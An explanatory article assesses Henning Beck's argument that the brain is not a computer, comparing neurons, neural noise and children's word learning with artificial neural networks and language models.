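# Henning Beck's argument that the brain is not a computer

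## Who Henning Beck is and which comparison he rejects

Henning Beck, born in 1983, is a German neuroscientist, author and public speaker. Since at least 2014 he has argued that the human brain does not work like a computer, and that comparisons between brains and artificial intelligence (AI) are therefore misleading. He makes this argument in books, interviews and talks, mostly for German-speaking audiences, by contrasting neurons with processors, a toddler with an image-recognition program, the 20-watt brain with a data centre, and a person with a chess program. How well each contrast supports his argument depends on what "computer" means in it, and people in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

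### Career and works

Beck studied biochemistry in Tübingen until 2008. He began his doctoral thesis at Tübingen's Hertie Institute for Clinical Brain Research and finished it in Ulm, according to London Speaker Bureau, an agency that offers him as a speaker. He received his doctorate in neuroscience from Tübingen in September 2012. That November he won the German science slam championship, according to the author note in his book *Hirnrissig* (2014). In a science slam, researchers explain their work in a few minutes to a lay audience, which chooses the winner. In 2013 he earned a diploma in project management at Berkeley, advised start-ups in Silicon Valley and published his book *Biologie des Geistesblitzes* ("biology of the flash of inspiration"). His publisher Hanser also lists regular articles in the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche* and the magazine *GEO*, and work at the Scene Grammar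 Lab, a research group in Frankfurt.

He has set out his view of brains and computers on at least these occasions:

- In *Hirnrissig* ("harebrained"), published in 2014, Beck listed the brain as a perfect computer among the popular myths of neuroscience.
- On 8 September 2016 the technical inspection company TÜV Nord published an interview, TÜV Nord's *The brain* (2016), in which he called AI "highly overrated".
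- Beck (2017), in *Irren ist nützlich* ("erring is useful"), gave the fullest statement: brains work by a completely different method from computers, and their errors are a strength. UNSW Press' *Henning Beck* dates an English-language edition to October 2019; its title, as in Wob's *Books by Henning Beck*, is *Scatterbrain*.
- In an undated interview with a reinsurance company, Munich Re's *The brain works with 20 watts*, he said that no direct comparison between the human brain and AI is possible.
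- On 18 November 2026 he gave a keynote in Vienna called "Gehirn vs. KI" ("brain versus AI"). An interview he had given the Austrian news site futurezone beforehand drew a critical reply from the consultant Januschewsky (2026), in *Henning Beck und KI*.

The account of *Hirnrissig* here is based on its introduction and opening chapter. The rest of the argument comes from the 2017 book and the interviews. These are popular works, and other researchers ran any experiments that support the points in them.

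### The myth of the perfect computer

*Hirnrissig* covers what its subtitle calls the 20.5 biggest neuromyths, including the beliefs that people use only ten percent of their brains and that the left hemisphere handles logic and the right handles art. Myth 15 is that the brain calculates like a perfect computer, and myth 15.5 is that the brain's storage space is practically unlimited.

In the introduction, written as a letter to the brain, Beck explains where he thinks the computer comparison comes from. Nobody knows exactly what has to happen for a thought to arise, he says, so people hastily declare that the brain works like a computer with a hard disk, working memory and a processor, because they know such things from their own world. He sees the same haste when the popular press calls one of the brain's many networks a "happiness centre" because it takes part in processing positive emotions.

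This is a plausible explanation of why the comparison is popular, but it does not show that the comparison is false, since a familiar machine could be the right model. Someone could also agree that the brain is not a "perfect" computer and still think it is a sloppy one. Beck acknowledges in the same introduction that a legend often has a true core, which people then embellish.

The history of such comparisons partly supports Beck. In the seventeenth century, Descartes compared nerves with the water pipes that moved mechanical statues in royal gardens. Nineteenth-century physiologists compared them with telegraph lines. The telephone exchange became the usual comparison in the early twentieth century, and the computer replaced it from the 1940s on. Nineteenth-century writers also used non-technical images, such as the polyp and the jellyfish, whose tentacles stood for a brain in constant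 exchange with its surroundings. Several comparisons coexisted because each highlighted a different aspect of the nervous system and suggested its own detailed hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses held up. For example, nerves do carry electrical signals, as the telegraph comparison implied, though not in the way a copper wire does.

### Hard disk, working memory and processor

The three components Beck describes belong to the von Neumann architecture, the usual design of a digital computer. In this design, a processor carries out instructions in sequence on data from a separate memory. To add two numbers, the processor fetches the instruction from working memory, loads the numbers from the addresses the instruction specifies, adds them, writes the result to another address and moves on to the next instruction. It does this billions of times a second. The hard disk keeps programs and files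 when the power is off. The arithmetic is exact, and a file stays the same, bit for bit, no matter how often someone opens it.

People do not calculate like that, and Beck demonstrates this with an exercise. He asks readers to start with a thousand, then add ten, a thousand, fifty, a thousand, thirty, a thousand, and finally ten. The tempting answer is 5,000, but the correct one is 4,100.

Beck's evidence from memory is stronger. He compares memories to tax receipts. An orderly person files each receipt in a labelled folder, but the brain, as Beck describes it, keeps them all in one heap, each with several marks, so that the bill from a business lunch can later help answer whether the restaurant was too expensive or what a colleague liked to eat. New memories stay for seconds or hours in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, and mainly the novel and useful ones last.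 People forget even details they see constantly. Beck cites a University of California, Los Angeles, study in which only one of 85 participants drew the Apple logo correctly at the first attempt, and fewer than half could pick it out from a set of slightly altered versions.

Another experiment in the book bears more directly on the comparison with a hard disk. Participants memorised a list of words from four categories (furniture, means of transport, vegetables and animals) and then practised a sequence on four keys. They were not told that the order of the keys followed the order of the categories. They learned the keys especially fast when the two patterns matched, and twelve hours later, those who had forgotten more of the word list were better at the keys. Beck's explanation, which he presents as a current hypothesis, is that less stable memories combine more easily with others. The finding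 is a correlation, so the forgetting may not have caused the improvement. Still, losing part of one file on a hard disk does not improve another file.

Beck regards the idea that the brain has unlimited storage as a myth, yet he told Munich Re that the number of thoughts or states a brain can have in a single moment exceeds the number of atoms in the universe by a huge factor. Both can be true, because even a small memory has a huge number of possible states. A set of n on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible states, so 266 switches, or about 33 bytes of computer memory, have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, commonly estimated at 10⁸⁰. Beck puts the number of neurons at 80 billion. If each is treated crudely as either firing or silent, there are 2 to the power of 80 billion possible patterns, but recording which pattern is present at a given moment takes only ten gigabytes.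 (This is not an estimate of what a brain can store, because lasting memories depend on the connections between neurons.) Beck is right about the huge number of states, but it does not set brains apart from computers, because any laptop also has more possible states than there are atoms in the universe.

### Artificial neural networks and language models

AI systems today run on digital processors and memory chips, and yet Beck's picture of files and exact results fits them poorly. Most of them are artificial neural networks: programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in several numbers x, multiplies each by the strength w of the connection it arrived on, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

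output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs to the next.

Programmers write the code for these operations, but training sets the connection strengths. The German periodical Trillium (2010) described the usual procedure using handwriting as an example. The network's output for a sample is compared with the result a person wants, such as the letter A, and a learning algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to minimize the difference. In the most common version, each strength w changes to w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η is a small step size. After many samples, the network outputs "A" for handwritten As it has never processed. This ability lies in thousands or billions of connection strengths together, not in a file labelled "A".

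A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into words and parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. From these numbers, the network calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. During training, the right answer is the piece that comes next in an existing text, so nobody has to label the examples. To generate text, the program picks one of the probable next pieces, appends it and starts again with the longer text. Januschewsky says this picking, known as sampling, is why the same question does not always get the same wording. After this initial training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and tasks with checkable results, until it can serve as a chatbot or an agent that operates other software.

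In *Irren ist nützlich*, Beck wrote that computers make no errors, and that when they do, they crash, whereas brains do not crash. That was too simple even for ordinary software, which can give a wrong result and keep running. It is plainly wrong for language models, because the processor can do every multiplication correctly while the model's answer is false, and the program then goes on to the next question. Beck's evidence about memory has a similar limit, since a trained network does not look up its knowledge in files either, and training it on new material can weaken what it learned before.

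### Three claims in one sentence

"The brain is a computer" can thus mean three different things:

- (a) The brain has the architecture of a desktop machine, with a processor, a working memory and stored files. This is the computer metaphor as Beck describes it.
- (b) The brain computes in the broad sense: physical processes in it systematically turn inputs into outputs in a way that a mathematical rule can describe, whatever the hardware.
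- (c) The brain resembles an artificial neural network, in that many simple connected units do the work and learning changes the strength of their connections.

An argument against the desktop architecture (a) need not affect (b) or (c). A slide rule, for example, can multiply without a processor or files. It is also an analogue device, so analogue processes can compute, even if Beck is right when he writes that the great ideas of the future will come from analogue thinking and not from digital machines.

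Few neuroscientists would defend (a) as a description of anatomy, but an entire discipline works on (b). The German daily FAZ (2019) presented "neural computation" as a route to the biological basis of human thought. It warned against translating "computational neuroscience" as computer-aided neuroscience, because the field also includes purely mathematical theory. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, opened a 1992 article with the sentence "The brain is a remarkable computer," but he did not mean that it contains computer parts such as a hard disk.

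Beck's wording often presupposes (b). He writes that recognising a singer on stage takes incomparably more computing effort than working out 35 × 27, although people find it much easier. In one chapter he promises to explain why the brain calculates best without numbers. In 2016 he told TÜV Nord that the brain needs far fewer computing steps than a machine to adapt to something new, and that anyone who understood its tricks could immediately use them to improve AI. He could hardly expect those tricks to improve AI if nothing the brain does were computable.

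Beck's position on (c) is harder to determine. The units of artificial networks derive from a simplified model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, and Beck's description of a thought as the activity pattern of many millions of nerve cells would suit an artificial network quite well. But brains and artificial networks could still differ greatly. In an interview with the German humanist news service hpd, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* (2026), the neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg argues that machines cannot develop genuine autonomy without an anchor in a real and social environment. His objection bears on (c) because it concerns trained networks themselves, and it doesn't depend on any comparison between the brain and a desktop computer.

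In the interviews Beck moves between the claims without saying so. When Munich Re asked him how brains differ from AI, he answered that computers take an input, process it and produce an output, whereas in the brain processing and output are the same thing, and that the brain does not compute individual steps with ones and zeros. His answer describes a conventional computer, although the question was about AI. He also leaves the future more open than his slogans suggest. In the same interview he said that a machine more intelligent than a human is conceivable in theory, but that the technology for it was missing.

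## How neurons process signals, and whether that rules out computation

Beck's case against the computer starts from his view, stated in *Hirnrissig*, that a thought is the activity pattern of many millions of nerve cells. That would make it very short-lived, because a nerve cell can produce a new signal 500 times a second. *Irren ist nützlich* compares the brain to an orchestra. Nobody can tell from a row of silent musicians which pieces they can play, and a single viola does not reveal the melody, because the music lies in how everyone plays together over time. When people think of their grandmother, Beck argues, the whole network takes on a characteristic state, rather than a single "grandmother cell" switching on. The information may even lie in the change from one state to the next. He finds it as pointless to ask how many thoughts a brain can have as how many songs an orchestra can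 play.

From this Beck concludes that the brain has neither data nor a fixed place to store them. He writes that a computer keeps its information when switched off, whereas the brain's information is only ever a fleeting state of the network. This goes too far, because Beck himself says one chapter earlier that nerve cells use energy to adapt their connections for long-term memories, and a changed connection is a form of physical storage. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually wake up with their memories. Computers also hold fleeting information, since ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

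Beck's other claim is that processing and output are the same thing in the brain. He explains it more fully in *Natural vs. artificial intelligence*, an interview with the software company CAS Software. He says people already shape the output while they are processing, because they have a goal before they understand something. When speaking, for example, he says a person has the idea and the end of the sentence in mind before starting, whereas a chatbot calculates one plausible word after another.

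Much of the evidence in Beck's books concerns behaviour, such as how well people remember a logo, rather than measurements of neurons. A reviewer of *Scatterbrain* in Australian Book Review estimated that perhaps half the science in it was merely labelled neuroscience. Testing his claims about neurons therefore requires other research.

### How a neuron sums its inputs and fires

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. Other neurons influence this voltage through synapses, the contact points between cells. When a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about a millisecond, reaches a synapse, the sending cell can release a chemical messenger, which opens channels in the receiving cell and shifts its voltage slightly, often by less than a millivolt. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage and inhibitory ones lower it or hold it down. Each shift fades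 within tens of milliseconds, so shifts add up only if they arrive close together, either in quick succession at one synapse or at many synapses at once. If they raise the voltage to a threshold of around −55 millivolts, the neuron fires its own spike, which travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the next synapses.

A common simplified model describes this with one equation:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I(t)

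V is the voltage, V₀ its resting value, I(t) the total input current at time t and R the cell's electrical resistance. The constant τ determines how quickly a shift away from V₀ fades. Whenever V reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. The equation leaves out much of the biology, but it turns inputs into outputs by a mathematical rule, as computation in the broad sense (claim b) requires.

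At this level, Beck's statement about processing and output makes sense. The spike that results from one neuron's summing is also the input to the next neurons, and no separate component collects the results. In *I of the Vortex*, the neuroscientist Llinas (2002) similarly called it misleading to compare the brain with hardware and the mind with software, since both are intertwined in the neurons themselves. But the layers of an artificial neural network pass on their results in the same way, and the brain as a whole has some division of labour. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo wrote that brains and computers resemble each other at the global level, because both have largely separate circuits for input, output, central processing and memory. When a tennis player returns a serve, for example, signals run from the eye to the brain,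 then to the spinal cord and the muscles.

Later research weakens Beck's example of speech. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced the internal activity of one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it wrote rhyming couplets. Activity representing a possible rhyme word, such as "rabbit", was present before the model produced the first word of the second line. Suppressing that activity made the model end the line with a different rhyme. A program that outputs one word at a time can therefore represent the end of a line in advance. This doesn't show that the program has a will or a goal in Beck's sense.

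### Parallel processing and the hundred-step argument

In Nautilus, Luo compares the speed of neurons with that of a personal computer, which can perform 10 billion elementary operations a second. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 spikes a second, and the fastest transmission across a synapse takes about a millisecond, so the brain's basic operations are roughly 10 million times slower than the computer's. Yet a professional tennis player can return a 160-mile-per-hour serve within a few hundred milliseconds.

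In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard turned this mismatch into an argument about how the brain must work. Suppose that recognising an object takes about half a second, and that one neural step, in which a cell sums its inputs, fires and affects the next cell, takes about 5 milliseconds. Then at most

500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100

steps fit one after another. A conventional program that recognises objects may need millions of steps in sequence, so the brain cannot be running such a program on its neurons. It must do a great deal of work at each step instead. Luo puts the average at around 1,000 inputs per neuron. If a million neurons take part, each step combines a billion inputs, and a hundred steps combine 100 billion.

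In the retina, for example, parallel circuits have extracted the location, direction and speed of the tennis ball by the time signals have crossed two or three synapses.

This helps in assessing Beck's remark to TÜV Nord that the brain needs far fewer computing steps than a computer. He was speaking of learning, but for recognition at least, the remark is true of steps in sequence and doubtful for the total number of operations. Beck also overstates the brain's speed. In *Hirnrissig*, he says that a brain recognises faces and pictures after only a few thousandths of a second, which would leave time for about one neural step. In a 1996 experiment, Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained an animal. Electrical signals from the brain began to differ between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds,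 which is enough time for some 30 steps.

The hundred-step argument rules out a long serial program, but Feldman and Ballard used it to support models much like today's artificial neural networks, not to argue against computation. A language model fits their limit well. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, passes each piece of text through 96 layers in sequence, and the chips carry out thousands of the multiplications in each layer at the same time. However, each layer involves several operations in a row, and the model repeats the whole pass for every new piece of text it writes. A serial machine can also reproduce the result of a parallel one by doing the simultaneous operations one after another. This takes longer, but parallelism does not change which problems a machine can solve in principle.

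### Neural noise

In *Irren ist nützlich*, Beck writes that imprecise thinking makes people superior to computers. Neurons are imprecise. A 32-bit number in a computer distinguishes about 4.2 billion values, whereas quantities in the nervous system, such as a neuron's firing rate, vary by a few percent, according to figures in Nautilus. One cause is that synapses are unreliable. An arriving spike only sometimes releases the chemical messenger, and at some synapses most spikes release none. The same stimulus can therefore produce different spikes each time.

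Averaging reduces this neural noise. If N neurons carry the same information and their errors are independent, the typical error σ of a single neuron shrinks to

σ / √N

If 100 neurons each have an independent error of 1 percent, their average has an error of about 0.1 percent. In practice the gain is smaller, because neighbouring neurons share some of their noise. In 1994 Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome measured an average correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. With that correlation, averaging 100 neurons reduces the error only to about 0.36 percent, and adding more neurons barely helps.

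Noise can also be useful. For example, if a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, a faint rhythmic signal that peaks at 9 can't trigger it without noise. A little noise sometimes pushes the input over the threshold, mostly at the signal's peaks, so the neuron's spikes follow the rhythm. Too much noise makes the neuron fire at any time and hides the rhythm again. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance. David Russell, Lon Wilkens and Frank Moss demonstrated it in 1999 with paddlefish, which find plankton by sensing its weak electric fields. Moderate electrical noise in the water let the fish detect plankton over a wider range, but stronger noise removed the benefit.

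These cases support Beck's general idea that imprecision can be a strength. They do not establish his larger claim that errors explain human creativity, because a randomly failing synapse is very different from forgetting a name or miscalculating a sum. In *Hirnrissig*, Beck uses "background noise" differently, to mean the brain's ongoing activity, which researchers have to filter out of their scans. This apparent noise may be the brain working on something other than the experimenter's task.

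Computers can use randomness too, as language models do when they sample the next piece of text. The probabilities come from a score zᵢ that the network gives each candidate i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. For two candidates with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance of being picked at T = 1 and an 88 percent chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the program nearly always picks the top candidate. Januschewsky regards fluctuating answers as a problem developers want to fix, not an essential trait of the technology. An operator can turn off most of a language model's randomness, which nobody can do with the brain's synapses. But a rule that yields probabilities is still a mathematical rule, so noise does not rule out computation in the broad sense.

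### The same stimulus in a different context

Beck told CAS Software that the brain is not a computer to switch on and off as needed, and that people think differently depending on their environment. The German original, *Natürliche vs. künstliche Intelligenz*, makes the narrower claim that people think *unterschiedlich gut* (better or worse) depending on their surroundings. Beck then recommends undisturbed work, exchange with colleagues and rest. This is advice about offices, but neurons also depend on context.

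In 1985, Jeffrey Moran and Robert Desimone showed that a neuron's response can depend on what the animal is attending to. They recorded from single neurons in V4, an area of the monkey's visual cortex. For each neuron, they looked for a stimulus that made it fire strongly, such as a red bar, and one that hardly affected it, such as a green bar. They then displayed both together in the part of the visual field the neuron responded to. The neuron fired strongly when the monkey attended to the red bar and much more weakly when the monkey attended to the green bar, although the picture on the screen was the same.

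A rule with two inputs, the picture and the direction of attention, can explain this result, but a lookup table with one fixed response for each picture cannot. Language models similarly depend on context. The word "bank" enters the network as the same list of numbers in every sentence. Each layer then calculates how relevant the earlier words are and mixes information from them into the list, weighted by relevance. As a result, the list for "bank" after "river" comes to differ from the one after "savings". Engineers call this operation attention, though its mechanism is quite different from that of attention in a monkey.

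### Marcus's reply

The psychologist Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, answered most of these objections before today's language models existed. He wrote that critics of the comparison usually have one kind of machine in mind, the serial computer that loads a program into memory and executes it step by step. He agreed that the brain is not a Macintosh or a PC, but there are many ways to build a computer. Desktop machines have always done some things in parallel, and graphics processors and multi-core chips do more. Computers don't have to be digital either, since most early ones were analogue.

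This reply works against Beck's claim that the brain cannot be a computer because it "does not compute individual steps using ones and zeros", as he told Munich Re. It may even concede too much to him, because a spike is a digital signal: a neuron either fires or does not, and all its spikes are about the same size. The summing before the spike is analogue, and most neurons in the retina send graded signals without spiking, so the brain uses both kinds of signal. *Chaotic Minds* (Durstewitz and Meyer-Lindenberg, 2013) also describes brains as performing computations on their inputs, but stresses that neurons work in a distributed, parallel way, whereas a standard computer has distinct components and responds to commands in sequence. The properties of neurons refute the desktop architecture (claim a) but not claim (b).

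The reply's weakness is that (b) is easy to satisfy. Marcus says that neural systems transmit signals, integrate information and turn inputs into outputs, and that computers do much the same. But in some sense a stomach also turns inputs into outputs. To say something informative about the brain, a researcher has to name the particular computation and derive predictions from it. Marcus accepts that the idea is useful only if it guides research. In 2014, he and two colleagues proposed that the brain might consist of reconfigurable building blocks, each for a task such as producing sequences or retrieving memories. They based the proposal on the field programmable gate array, a chip whose logic blocks engineers can rearrange for different tasks. In his essay, Marcus presents the proposal as a starting point and does not report a test of it.

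The philosopher Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow-acting and too bound up with the body for the yes-or-no logic that she thinks underlies all computation. But analogue computers compute without yes-or-no logic, and equations can describe slow chemical processes as well as fast electrical ones. Her point about chemistry and the body matters more for comparing the brain with artificial neural networks.

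### Biological and artificial neurons

Marcus's argument does not show that brains resemble those networks (claim c), and here Beck has more support. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (April 2025) describes the differences. The units in an artificial network usually all follow the same simple formula. Biological neurons differ in shape, in the messengers they release and in the way they fire, and even neurons of the same type vary. One maggot neuron, which signals when the body has stretched too far, has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. A modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. This counts against (c), because one unit is a poor substitute for one neuron, but it also supports (b), because a network can only match a neuron if the neuron's behaviour follows a rule that the network can learn.

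Neuromodulators are chemical messengers that act more slowly and spread more widely than signals between two cells, changing how whole regions respond for seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that one would have no idea where to put them in an artificial network. Unlike a language model, the brain also has a body to keep alive and constantly interacts with it. The brain receives signals about hunger from the gut, uses daylight to set the body's clock, and regulates temperature, blood pressure and heartbeat.

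Researchers don't yet know how much these differences matter for thinking. Some may be important only for keeping cells alive, and engineers can imitate others. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found in preliminary work that a network learned better when its artificial neurons fired at different rates. Ramaswamy expects that giving networks the kind of information neuromodulators carry would help them keep learning, as brains do. If that works, these biological details would be computational tricks of the sort Beck hoped to find in 2016, and engineers could use them to improve AI.

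Neuroscientists also disagree about how to describe the relationship between artificial neural networks and the brain. In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *AI doesn't really have a clue what it's doing* (2026), the researcher Gabriele Lohmann says that these networks are modelled on the structure of the human brain, but thinks language models do not understand what they are doing. The historian Matthew Cobb calls even the original comparison, the McCulloch and Pitts model, "complete rubbish". The history supports a position between the two. The layers in image-recognition networks came from studies of the cat's visual cortex, but backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust the connections, did not come directly from neuroscience.

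### Comparing models with brain recordings

Researchers can also test the resemblance directly by checking whether a model's internal activity predicts a brain's activity. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues did this in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They recorded about 100 hours of everyday hospital conversations from four epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. They ran the conversations through Whisper, an OpenAI neural network that turns speech into text, and extracted the lists of numbers it produced for each word at different stages. Using part of the recordings, they fitted a linear formula that converts these numbers into the signal at each electrode, then tested it on conversations they had not used for fitting.

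The formula predicted the brain signals in the new conversations. Numbers from Whisper's speech-processing stage predicted activity better in brain areas for hearing and moving the mouth, while numbers from its language stage predicted activity better in higher language areas. Language-related signals came before speech-related ones when patients spoke, and after them when patients listened. Whisper's numbers also predicted the activity better than traditional linguistic categories such as phonemes and parts of speech.

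Such results need careful controls. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed several earlier comparisons in 2024 and found that some scores depended on how researchers had divided the data. Brain signals change slowly, so if neighbouring moments end up in both the fitting data and the test data, a trivial formula based only on the similarity of nearby moments can score higher than a language model. Goldstein's team tested on separate conversations, which guards against this error. But a good linear prediction shows only that the network and the brain represent some of the same information about speech, not that they arrive at it by similar steps. A network evidently doesn't need neuromodulators or a body to represent this information.

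## The toddler and the smoke detector: learning from one example, on 20 watts

A network and a brain that represent some of the same information about speech may still need very different amounts of experience to learn it. Beck illustrated this difference in 2016, when he told TÜV Nord that a computer needs the latest programs and tens of thousands of pictures to say with 70 percent probability that it is looking at a cat. His two-year-old neighbour had seen a cat only once and was 100 percent sure. Standing in the hallway with Beck one day, the boy looked up and said, "Oh, a smoke detector." Beck doubted that the parents had shown him 100,000 smoke detectors first. He said that the boy had seen it once and got it immediately, and that computers can't do that.

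He made the same point about words to Munich Re. He said that people can use a new word such as "Brexit" after hearing it once because they understand the idea behind it, and that the computer systems of the time could not do this.

The smoke detector story is an anecdote, and nobody counted how often the boy had seen one or heard the word. Toddlers can also be sure of a word and use it wrongly, as when they call a cow "doggie". In 1980 the psychologist Leslie Rescorla found that six children had applied about a third of their first 75 words too widely.

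Beck's accuracy figure for the computer was out of date. He gives no source, but it resembles a result from 2012. The blog post *google brain* (2012) recounts how Google researchers trained a huge neural network for three days on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. One unit in the network came to respond to cats, and it distinguished them from other pictures with about 75 percent accuracy. By early 2014, the winner of a public contest to distinguish cats from dogs had reached 98.9 percent. The contest supplied 25,000 labelled pictures, and the winning network had already trained on other photographs, so Beck was still right that programs needed a great many pictures.

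### What children keep after one hearing

Beck calls the boy's feat fast mapping, which he defines as understanding something after seeing it once. The term goes back to an experiment that Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett published in 1978. According to their paper, *Acquiring a Single New Word*, they wanted to expose children to a new word once, without any hint of a lesson. They chose "chromium" as a name for olive green and had a nursery school teacher use it during an ordinary classroom activity. The teacher pointed out two trays, one olive and one in a familiar colour, and asked a child to bring the chromium one, "not the blue one".

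Thom and Sandhofer (2009) report that all the children fetched the intended tray. But a child who knew "blue" could easily find it by elimination, since only one other tray was left. Wojcik (2013) reports in the review *Remembering New Words* that in a harder test seven to ten days later, 8 of 19 children picked out the right colour from nine objects. Random guessing would have given about two correct choices, or somewhat more if the children ruled out colours they could already name. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and after another week or so 10 of the 19 understood it.

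Many later experiments tested children immediately, which made word learning look effortless. When the test came later, children had forgotten a good deal. In one study that Wojcik describes, about 70 percent of three-year-olds understood a new word straight after the lesson, just over 30 percent a week later and just over 10 percent after a month. In another study, two-year-olds worked out for themselves which object a new word referred to. Five minutes later, they couldn't pick out that object when the others on the table were equally new to them.

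Children remember a new word much better when an adult helps during the lesson. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name and had the three-year-olds say it, just over 60 percent still knew the word after a month. Two-year-olds remembered the word after the five-minute delay if an adult named the object directly. The 2021 paper *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* therefore calls fast mapping only the first stage of learning a word.

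This weakens Beck's version. He asked TÜV Nord how the brain makes a connection "that it never ever forgets", but most young children forget a word they have heard once. The boy in the hallway may well have needed several reminders before he could name a smoke detector unprompted, which is harder than picking one out.

### A trained model and a made-up word

Beck compares a child who has learned a great deal with a program that starts from nothing. By his second birthday, a child has spent about 8,000 hours awake, looking at things from all sides and hearing people name them. He can tell an object from the ceiling behind it, and he knows what a lamp is. This knowledge narrows down what a new word can mean. Children tend to assume that each object has only one name, so they apply an unfamiliar word to the object they can't yet name. The boy also inherits the results of evolution, which Beck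 himself says has given the brain a head start of a few million years.

The fair comparison for a toddler is a program that has also learned a lot before it gets one new example. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published such a program in December 2015, before Beck gave his interview. It had learned from 30 alphabets how people build letters out of pen strokes. They then showed it a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked it to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. The program was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people. Handwritten characters are much simpler than hallways, but the claim that "computers can't do that" was already too sweeping.

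Language models handle new words through in-context learning, using examples in the prompt without changing their connection strengths. Suppose someone types, "A plimmet is a folding stool that anglers carry on their backs. Write a sentence about two plimmets." The model has never processed the word, so the software cuts it into familiar pieces, perhaps "plim" and "met". When "plimmets" appears in the second sentence, the network mixes in information from the first, as it does for "bank" after "river", so the numbers for the new word come to reflect stools, folding and fishing. The model might then write, "The two friends unfolded their plimmets by the river."

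In symbols, the model calculates

p(next piece | prompt, w)

where w stands for all its connection strengths. Training changes w. In-context learning changes only the prompt. When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they gave it definitions of invented words and asked for sentences using them, and they judged it proficient. The Munich Re interview is undated, so Beck may have been right about the systems he knew, but this claim no longer holds. His examples are also easier than they look. "Brexit" joins "Britain" and "exit", and "Teuro", his other example, joins the German word for "expensive" to "euro". Anyone who knows the parts has most of the meaning already.

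Beck could reply that using a word is not the same as understanding it. A more concrete difference is that the model loses "plimmet" when the conversation ends, unless other software saves a note and inserts it into a later prompt, or developers include the word in further training. The child forgets too, but he retains some of what he hears and keeps learning as he goes about his day.

### How much children hear and models read

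The amount of experience needed to get that far supports Beck more strongly than the smoke detector does. Children hear about 17,000 words a day on average, according to the 2021 paper on toddlers' memory. That makes

17,000 × 365 × 2 ≈ 12 million words by the age of two

and about 124 million by the age of 20. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text. At the usual rough rate of three English words to four tokens, this is about 27 trillion words, or over two million times what the toddler has heard. At 17,000 words a day, a child would need more than four million years to hear as many.

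The raw ratio exaggerates the difference, because a child also learns from seeing, touching and being corrected, while Qwen3 was trained on 119 languages and dialects, programming and much else that no toddler knows. Researchers have therefore tried training networks on less text. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words. On a test of grammar, the best model in its first year did about as well as Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens. But the BabyLM model had gone over its 100 million words many times, and it had picked up far less knowledge about the world.

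In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University came closer to matching Beck's toddler. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years, along with the words people spoke near him. The network matched a word to the right one of four pictures about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So a network can learn some words from a small part of one child's experience, without millions of labelled photographs. But it needed many examples of each word, and it still probably did worse than a two-year-old would.

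In his interview with hpd, von der Malsburg makes an argument close to Beck's. He says deep learning cannot by itself relate the endless variety of sensory patterns to a few abstract schemes, so it depends on examples that people produce at great expense. Developers train humanoid robots on billions of demonstrated movements, whereas any child can see that a crude line drawing shows grandma. He thinks this is because networks represent objects as unstructured collections of features instead of as wholes with spatially arranged parts. Nobody has established that this is the cause, but the shortage of good explanations also fits Beck's remark that the brain's shortcuts are a mystery.

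### Where trained models still fail

Even after all that training, models are less dependable than people at answering questions about simple pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86 percent when they had to get all four close variants of a question right on repeated tries.

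Some drop is unavoidable. If a model has a 97 percent chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 89 percent.

Two findings matter more for Beck's comparison. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

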